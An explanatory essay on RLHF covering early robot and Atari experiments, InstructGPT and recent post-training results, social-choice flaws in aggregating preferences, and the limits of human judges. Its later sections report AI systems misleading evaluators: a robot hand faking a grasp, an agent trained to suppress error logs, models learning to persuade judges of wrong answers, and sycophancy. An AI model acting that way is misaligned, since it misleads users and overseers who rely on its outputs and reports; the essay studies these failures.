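Best-of-n has no β to tune, and the scale of the scores doesn't matter because it uses only their order. But each user request requires generating n answers instead of one, and the KL grows so slowly with n that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers. Researchers who study what happens to true reward under heavy optimisation still find it useful, because they can set the amount of optimisation exactly by choosing n.

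### The robots and games of 2017

The experiments of Christiano and colleagues are unusually good evidence because the researchers could check the results against the true reward, which isn't possible for a chatbot. They hid the robots' reward formulas and the games' scores from the agent, trained it on comparisons, and then measured how much of the hidden reward it earned.

The agents began with random behaviour, so there was no reference policy worth staying close to. The researchers used two algorithms other than PPO: trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the size of each update, for the robot tasks, and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games.

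With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Human comparisons usually ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those from a scripted judge that knew the true reward. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the scripted judge. The instructions had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the upright bonus in the official reward formula. With 1,400 scripted comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier.

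The seven Atari games gave more mixed results. With scripted comparisons, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It never did so on Breakout or Space Invaders, though it improved a lot on both. Training on 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the agent trained on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the game's score at first, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

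The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. A simulated two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent playing Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background confused it.

These results show that the two steps can work together when people can easily judge a clip, but they don't support fine comparisons. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, while the others average three or five. The researchers also supplied the judgements for the new behaviours and for two of the eight robot tasks. For an Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and judging about $36 at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of human comparisons further would not have saved much money.

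### Summaries and InstructGPT

In 2020, OpenAI researchers applied the method to summarising Reddit posts, using PPO with a KL penalty. Judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those the posters wrote 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained with the method also summarised news articles well without training on news.

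The comparison with the larger model matters most. Imitation trains a model to match the quality of its examples, and people on Reddit don't always summarise their posts with care. A reward model can give higher scores to summaries that are better than the typical human example, provided that the policy sometimes writes them. Because some of the Reddit summaries are hasty, a 61% win rate against them doesn't mean that the model writes better than a careful person.

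InstructGPT extended this to almost anything a user might ask. Hired labellers wrote the example answers for the first of its three training stages, and OpenAI used PPO for the last. OpenAI reported that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs about 85% of the time.

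GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so these figures measure the combined effect of all the later training, including training on the labellers' examples. People also preferred InstructGPT to models that OpenAI had trained on the examples alone. This comparison is better evidence that the reward model and PPO helped, though the gain was smaller than the gain over GPT-3.

PPO also lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. OpenAI reduced these drops by mixing updates on the original pre-training text into the reward training, and labellers liked the answers just as much.

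These experiments show that people comparing two outputs tend to choose the one from the trained model. The training made chatbots far more useful, but this preference does not establish that the system is aligned. About 40 contractors labelled the InstructGPT data under OpenAI's instructions, and their preferences may not match everyone's. They judged individual answers to fairly ordinary requests, which tells us little about how the model behaves in unusual situations or when nobody is checking. Judges can also prefer an answer that contains a mistake they missed. In the 2017 experiments, researchers could have found such errors by checking the true reward, but a preference rate can't reveal them because it comes from the same kind of judgement that trained the model.

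### What preference training adds to a current model

Newer reports often give scores after each stage of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks.

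| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

Preference training raised the chat score by 27.5 points, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it by about ten. Scores on AIME, a mathematics test, rose far more during reinforcement learning than during preference training. Safety fell by 3.2 points during preference training and only partly recovered afterwards. The drop is small, but it is a reason not to treat a higher preference score as a sign of better alignment. A language model judged the chat test, so the 27.5-point gain doesn't directly measure what people prefer.

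The training data also did not consist mainly of human preferences. For the Olmo models that reason at length before answering, the researchers took the preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. The Instruct models were trained on similar pairs and on others that a language model had judged.

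Much of the benefit seems to come from the contrast between good and bad answers. On a 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with bad ones raised it to 72.9. This is good evidence for learning from comparisons, but it has little to do with human values.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains a further weakness of tables like the one above. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence of stages can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits. The paper therefore trains models along five different paths, with some stages missing or in a different order.

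Ettinger and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning instead, and 74.1 after adding DPO and then reinforcement learning. DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so reinforcement learning did not make DPO redundant. Each figure comes from one run, and differences this small could change in another.

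*Rufus-Air* is a closer test of RLHF itself, because it uses a learned reward model and reports scores immediately before and after the RLHF stage. The team had noticed that answers grew longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and that no earlier stage checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. They ran GRPO on 75,815 prompts, with a penalty for excessive length. On Arena-Hard v2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an early GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the three other benchmarks reported for this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

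So RLHF can improve open-ended answers without much damage elsewhere, at least according to the language model that judged Arena-Hard. This stage also aimed to reduce harm, but its results include no test of harmfulness. The finished model still scored below GLM-4.5-Air, another model built from the same base, which scored 60.3% on creative writing.

The choice of prompts mattered a lot. Training on an unfiltered version of the prompt set made the model noticeably worse at coding and instruction following. A more varied set, HelpSteer3, was hard for the reward model to score reliably. When the policy was trained on it, the reward rose slowly and scientific reasoning got worse. The team also excluded prompts with complex instructions, because the reward model couldn't detect whether an answer had followed them.

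### Its place among the stages of training

RLHF was the final step in InstructGPT's recipe, and arguably the most important. In *Rufus-Air* it is also last, but it follows seven other steps, which cover SFT, reasoning, coding, following instructions and three kinds of tool use. The order largely reflects how easily a policy can exploit each reward. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but a learned preference score is easier to exploit, so the team puts RLHF last and limits how long it runs. The researchers report that this order worked but don't claim it is the best one.

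Many training recipes leave out preference training. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work because it works well for shaping taste but poorly for improving correctness. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says a reward model would only have added noise, since a program could check the answer to every prompt in Mellum2's reinforcement learning.

There are exceptions. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent reasoning models skip preference training, but the team kept it because it improved their results. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model that goes through two stages of DPO and has no separate SFT stage. The first DPO stage covers broad preferences, and the second trains the model for research tasks with tools. Its developers could drop the SFT stage because they had already mixed instruction data into earlier training.

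Preference judgements can also be used in training without being called that. In the reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3's reasoning models, about a fifth of the prompts are general chat, and a language model grades the answers to them from 0 to 1. When the researchers trained only on exact instructions, the model got better at following them but its chat score fell. Mixing in the graded chat kept the chat score up without hurting instruction following.

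All of this evidence comes from models whose developers published their methods in detail. According to *Rufus-Air*, such accounts are rare, and most reports omit what another team would need to repeat the work, so it is hard to say how much of a leading commercial chatbot's behaviour now comes from preference training.

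## What is lost when many people's preferences become one score?

The Bradley–Terry formula puts disagreement between judges down to chance, but people also disagree because they want different things.

Labellers in early RLHF projects often disagreed with each other or with the researchers. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% for OpenAI's summarisation work, InstructGPT and an early Anthropic assistant, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

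A newer paper, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), uses a different measure, the average share of annotators who sided with the majority on each pair. It was 63% in a dataset called MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. These figures mean less agreement than the similar older ones, because if 74% of people prefer one answer, two people picked at random agree only 62% of the time. The MultiPref figure is oddly low, since four people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%. It probably depends on how the researchers counted ties or which pairs they kept.

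None of these rates separates carelessness from real differences in taste or values, and the usual fit doesn't separate them either.

### From a split vote to a single answer

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, but no information about the person who judged them. Halpern and colleagues note that when several people have judged the same pair of answers, developers often keep only the majority's choice, so many datasets also lose any record of disagreement.

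If the training data keeps individual votes, the reward model still reflects the disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. The fitted gap between the two answers' rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Policy training can then turn this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the best policy at β = 1 gives the short answer 60% of the time, matching the vote. At β = 0.1 it gives the short answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the long answer almost never see it.

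### Small gains for most, large gains for a few

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always judges action A to be worth 1, but judges action B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its value. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. If B were worth 1,000 in its good cases, its average would be 400, but the comparisons would be the same. In effect, the option with the better median (1 for A, 0 for B) beats the one with the better mean.

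The arithmetic is the same if the 40% and 60% are different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

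The researchers call a student's income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Other examples are the labeller's identity and the instructions they were following.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there is hidden context, the standard fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. In an election where voters rank every option, this is equivalent to giving an option one point for every rival that a voter places below it.

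The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each option's score is zero. For option a, this means

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other options b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it really gets. Because σ always rises, a higher score goes with more predicted wins, and so with more real ones. The result assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a reward model free to give any option any score.

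This can differ from average welfare. Suppose the college chatbot can give advice on the application essay, list scholarships, or explain the grant. The table shows how much each answer is worth to three invented groups of students, who always choose the answer worth more to them.

| | Share of students | Essay | Scholarships | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off | 55% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle-income | 25% | 1 | 4 | 3 |
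| Low-income | 20% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Average welfare** | | 2.45 | 2.85 | **3.85** |
| **Average win rate** | | 55% | **62.5%** | 32.5% |
| **Fitted score** | | 0.63 | **0.84** | 0 |

The grant answer does the most good on average but gets the lowest score. The essay answer comes second, even though a majority of students (55%) prefer it to both alternatives. The scholarship answer gets the highest score because few students put it last.

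A better algorithm could not fix this using the same data. If the grant answer were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, every student would still make the same choices, but the scholarship answer would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

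The fit does recover that ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Giving less weight to extreme preferences hurts the low-income students here, but it would limit the influence of a small group of fanatics.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can get. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the person prefers the better of two answers with probability σ(s × the difference in utility). At s = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has some population for which the best possible average utility is at least 2.5 times what the method achieves. For large s, the worst-case ratio for standard RLHF is at least about twice this lower bound, and it can grow exponentially with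 s under a KL constraint. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises win rates against rival policies instead of a score, matches the lower bound. These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare a typical chatbot loses.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose half the well-off students in the table pretend to like the scholarship answer least. Its average win rate falls to 48.75%, and their favourite, the essay answer, wins. If all of them do this, the grant answer wins instead. Paid contractors have little reason to lie, but users who care about a political topic might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed fitting method, the Median-of-MLEs, that approximately removes the incentive.

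### Which voting axioms does the usual fit violate?

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties a good rule ought to have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test the usual fit against two of them:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score.
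- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the reward model is able to rank every pair as the majority does, the fit should produce that ranking.

They prove that the usual fit can violate both when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The result applies to a language model whose developers train only a new scoring layer.

The Pareto violation is surprising because the fit ranks two answers in an order that nobody prefers. Suppose answers have two features, x and y. One group wants x + y to be high, and the other wants x to be low. If we lower an answer's x by a tiny amount and raise its y by twice as much, both groups prefer the new version. But if the rest of the data contains comparisons between answers that are much further apart, these can lead the fit to reward x alone, in which case the new version scores lower.

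Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve very different answers. They prove that violations remain possible even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. With a reward model of unlimited flexibility, the fit becomes the Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality but, as the table shows, not majority consistency. They could also restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums by spreading the comparisons evenly in all directions and making them equally long, but real datasets are not this regular.

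Sometimes there is no majority ranking. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to show that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the data. If the data include only A–B and B–C comparisons, A gets the highest score, although most people prefer C to A.

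The proofs show that violations can happen, but not that they are common in real preference data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF satisfies majority consistency if a single person labels each comparison. This is only slightly reassuring, because one person's label doesn't tell developers what most people think.

No rule can satisfy every attractive axiom. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, the classic proof of this, to RLHF. Some axioms also conflict with other goals we might have. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size, and proves that this violates majority consistency except in a limiting case. In the college example, following the majority would choose the answer with the lowest average welfare, so I don't think violating majority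 consistency is a serious fault.

Violating Pareto optimality is harder to excuse, and it can be avoided, since Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. But the axiom applies only when all voters agree, and large groups of people rarely do. As Hollender and Kraiczy point out, it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that is worse than another by every principle should not get a higher score.

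### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0, the model predicts that 92% of people will prefer A when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

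They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which people had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which criterion applied to each pair. The mean-and-spread version detected the mixture. Answers explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half.

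The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. The table below includes a second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. The cautious variant scores an answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
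|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional and cautious, combined data | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since predicting a range did not help by itself. The caution also lowered helpfulness by two points compared with the standard model. These tests covered only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them. Caution suits harmful requests, but it can also penalize any answer that some people value highly and others dislike.

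Another option is to learn a separate reward for each person or group. MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy for whichever group it serves worst. With the true values in the college table, it would choose the grant answer, whose lowest value to any group is 2. But comparisons don't reveal true values or put different groups' scores on a common scale, so developers have to decide what "worst" means. Training a personal reward model also requires knowing who made each judgement, and there may be few judgements per person. Halpern and colleagues worry that such models could create echo chambers.

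Their proposal doesn't require knowing who the labellers are. It uses a weighted ensemble of reward models and aims for pairwise calibration, which means that if 70% of people prefer one answer to another, models with 70% of the weight should score it higher. Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but a small one can come close, and the number of models required depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the number of people. In practice, the researchers add one model at a time and train each on the errors that remain.

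Researchers built ensembles of eight reward models for each of four datasets, one of which used simulated judges. Two to four models were often enough to match the split in people's votes better than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains levelled off at about six. That baseline is fairly easy to beat. If 70% of people prefer an answer, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09, while an ordinary reward model could predict the 70% correctly from the gap between its scores for the two answers. The ensemble's main advantage is that each member can be used to train a different policy. Users could then choose a policy, see answers from several, or get one at random.

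The researchers had the members rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts instead of training those policies. The rankings differed, which suggests that the policies would too. But the members need not match any real group. If half of people want short answers and half want formal ones, anonymous comparisons can't show whether these are the same people.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to using preferences as the target, even when there is only one person to satisfy. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a preference leaves most of this out. A labeller might choose the warm answer because it is kind, or because a good assistant ought to answer that way, but the reward model gets the same label in both cases.

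Some values arguably can't be measured on a common scale. A person might think that neither a kind answer nor a frank one is better, without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, making the frank answer slightly clearer would make it the better one, but often it doesn't. A single score can't represent this, because it must either rank one answer higher or rate them equally. Preferences also change over time and with context, while a dataset records them once.

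Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

One reply is that RLHF already does some of this, because labellers usually follow instructions about what makes a good answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which builds on this criticism, treats their choices as judgements about whether an answer meets certain standards, not as eventual users' preferences. If so, the objection applies more to what developers say they are modelling than to the two steps themselves, because a reward model can also learn judgements about a standard.

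People can still disagree about which standards to adopt and how to weigh them when they conflict. The Pareto problem can also arise when developers combine a few principles into one score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. I find their criticism of preferences more convincing than the claim that negotiated standards would be easier to combine.

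### Is the method neutral about whose preferences count?

Leike and colleagues say that reward modelling is neutral about whose preferences to use. This is true in the sense that developers can fit a reward model to judgements from nurses, teenagers or anyone else. The position is also reasonable for the case they studied, which had only one user.

Training a model on many people's preferences requires combining them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every preference-learning objective contains a rule for making collective decisions, even if developers didn't choose it deliberately. The standard rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those that matter a great deal to a few people.

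The winner also depends on how often each pair of answers is compared. In the college example, the scholarship answer wins if all three pairs appear equally often. With the same students and the same preferences, the essay answer wins if essay–scholarship pairs appear more than two and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. A policy that rarely writes about the grant could easily produce such a dataset.

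Developers also choose the labellers. Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, which screened out some disagreement before it fitted a reward model.

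## What happens when people cannot judge the output well?

Labellers who want the same thing can still agree on the wrong answer. If they all overlook the same bug in a program, their votes are unanimous and the reward model learns to rate the program as good. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the labellers all make the same mistake.

The two-step method relies on people finding it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. Leike and colleagues list this as one of their two main assumptions, but they claim it only for "many tasks". "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights.

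### Why judging might be easier than doing

Many everyday cases support the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. Peer reviewers routinely assess research that would have taken them years to do, and most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one even if they couldn't write a novel themselves.

Leike and colleagues also draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. One example is finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. With known algorithms, this can take exponential time in the worst case, but we can quickly check a proposed route by following the roads and ticking off the towns. In the analogy, the agent proposes the route and the user checks it. Computer scientists use NP for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P for those that are also quick to solve. Most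 believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Problems in NP have quick checks by definition, so the analogy is no evidence that a business plan or a piece of medical advice has one. The asymmetry also disappears if the agent claims that the map has no such round trip, since nobody knows a quick way to check that in general. Many claims we want to check about an AI system's work are negative in this way, such as that a program has no security hole or that a summary leaves out nothing important.

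Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception to their assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't judge a bare "yes". They argue that the assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. They also list work that people can't judge unaided, such as machine code, a large corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take a long time to appear.

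Casper and colleagues separate problems that better practice could fix within RLHF from "fundamental" ones that would require a different method. They class labellers' careless mistakes as fixable. Labellers are often paid per example, which encourages them to rush, and some pass the work to a chatbot. But they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, and cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

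### When the judge sees only part of what happened

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips saw one flat image and couldn't tell the difference. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

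Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. Let s be everything that happened in an episode, and let G(s) be its true return. The judge sees only O(s), such as a camera image or a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have happened. The judge then values the episode at its expected return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

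The sum runs over every episode s′ that might have happened. If judges choose between episodes by the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of G, then a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs. Training the policy therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, when it should maximise J, the average of G.

In one example, an agent is tasked with installing software called CUDA on a user's computer. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it with normal logging, or attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages. The judge reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure.

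In an invented example, half of all installation attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −4. If the judge thinks a silent log has a 25% chance of concealing a failure, the log's expected value is 0.25 × −4, or −1.

| Agent's choice | True average return | Average return according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
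| Install with normal logging | **2** | 2 |
| Install with errors hidden | 1 | **2.5** |

Normal logging is the best choice, but RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because the judge rates a log that shows no errors above one that shows a failure. If the judge suspected a hidden failure more than half the time, the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors. In simulations of this example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour changed exactly where their theory predicted.

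Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The agent should skip the installation, because skipping is worth 0 and a visible attempt is worth −1.2 on average. But skipping leaves a silent log, which the judge values at −3.6, so the agent makes a visible attempt that will probably fail. In another of the paper's examples, an agent produces a long log that the user would rather not read, because a distrustful judge would otherwise assume that the agent had done nothing.

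Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates a policy's episodes, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. Compared with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher.
- **Overjustification** means that E⁻ and J are both lower.

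They prove that if observations are deterministic and RLHF's best policy isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that RLHF would not choose. This follows from the definitions, because J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. Moving from the truly best policy to the RLHF policy raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. This means that E⁺ rises, E⁻ falls, or both. If E⁺ rises, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs also rises. If E⁻ falls, it shows overjustification, because J also falls.

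"Deceptive" here doesn't imply intent by the agent. The result also depends on the judge not knowing which policy produced the episode. If the judge knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because the judge would know that the agent hides errors and would not be misled by its silence.

One possible fix is to include the judge's belief, B, in the model. If developers know B, they can look for a return function whose expected values under B explain the judge's choices. In four small simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while this version found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not fully determine the return function.

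More comparisons wouldn't solve that problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 6 and 6 fit the judge's choices as well as values of 0 and 12, but training on the second pair would teach the agent to suppress errors. When the comparisons leave only one possible return function, the researchers prove that small mistakes about B cause only small mistakes in that function. But developers would still need a good estimate of B. It varies between people, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state.

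Casper and colleagues classify partial observability as a fixable problem. That seems right for the robot hand, where the researchers noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. It is more doubtful for an agent whose logs run to thousands of lines, since a judge who could see everything still wouldn't have time to read it all.

### When an answer persuades the judge

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote a solution to a difficult problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset.

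The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

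They then hired 35 people for the reading task and ten students with Python experience for the programming task. The judges had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests on the programs. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
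|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, gives a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

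The judges tried as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But after RLHF, the model answering reading questions invented more plausible evidence and stuck to one position, whereas before it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer obvious errors. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own three to five tests, and the incorrect programs often passed them all.

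The judges in the reading task did get an explanation, so these results are relevant to the yes-or-no exception. Explanations may be easier to evaluate than to write when the judge has time to check them, but when the judge is short of time, a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. During training, the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

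The policy was also missing most of each passage, because the code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. In their reruns, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

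They repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the full passage made a large difference, but the lack of it wasn't the only cause of the original pattern.

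Wen and colleagues defended their choices in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in RL software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. That situation is reasonable to study, but the human judges in their experiment did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent, and the original paper didn't mention this.

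The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the effect, but it doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. Their critique weakens the programming result less. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

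Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The best-known example is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Other experiments support this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80% after RLHF, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which bias in the preference data skews the reward and makes a model agree with its users more.

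### Recursive reward modelling

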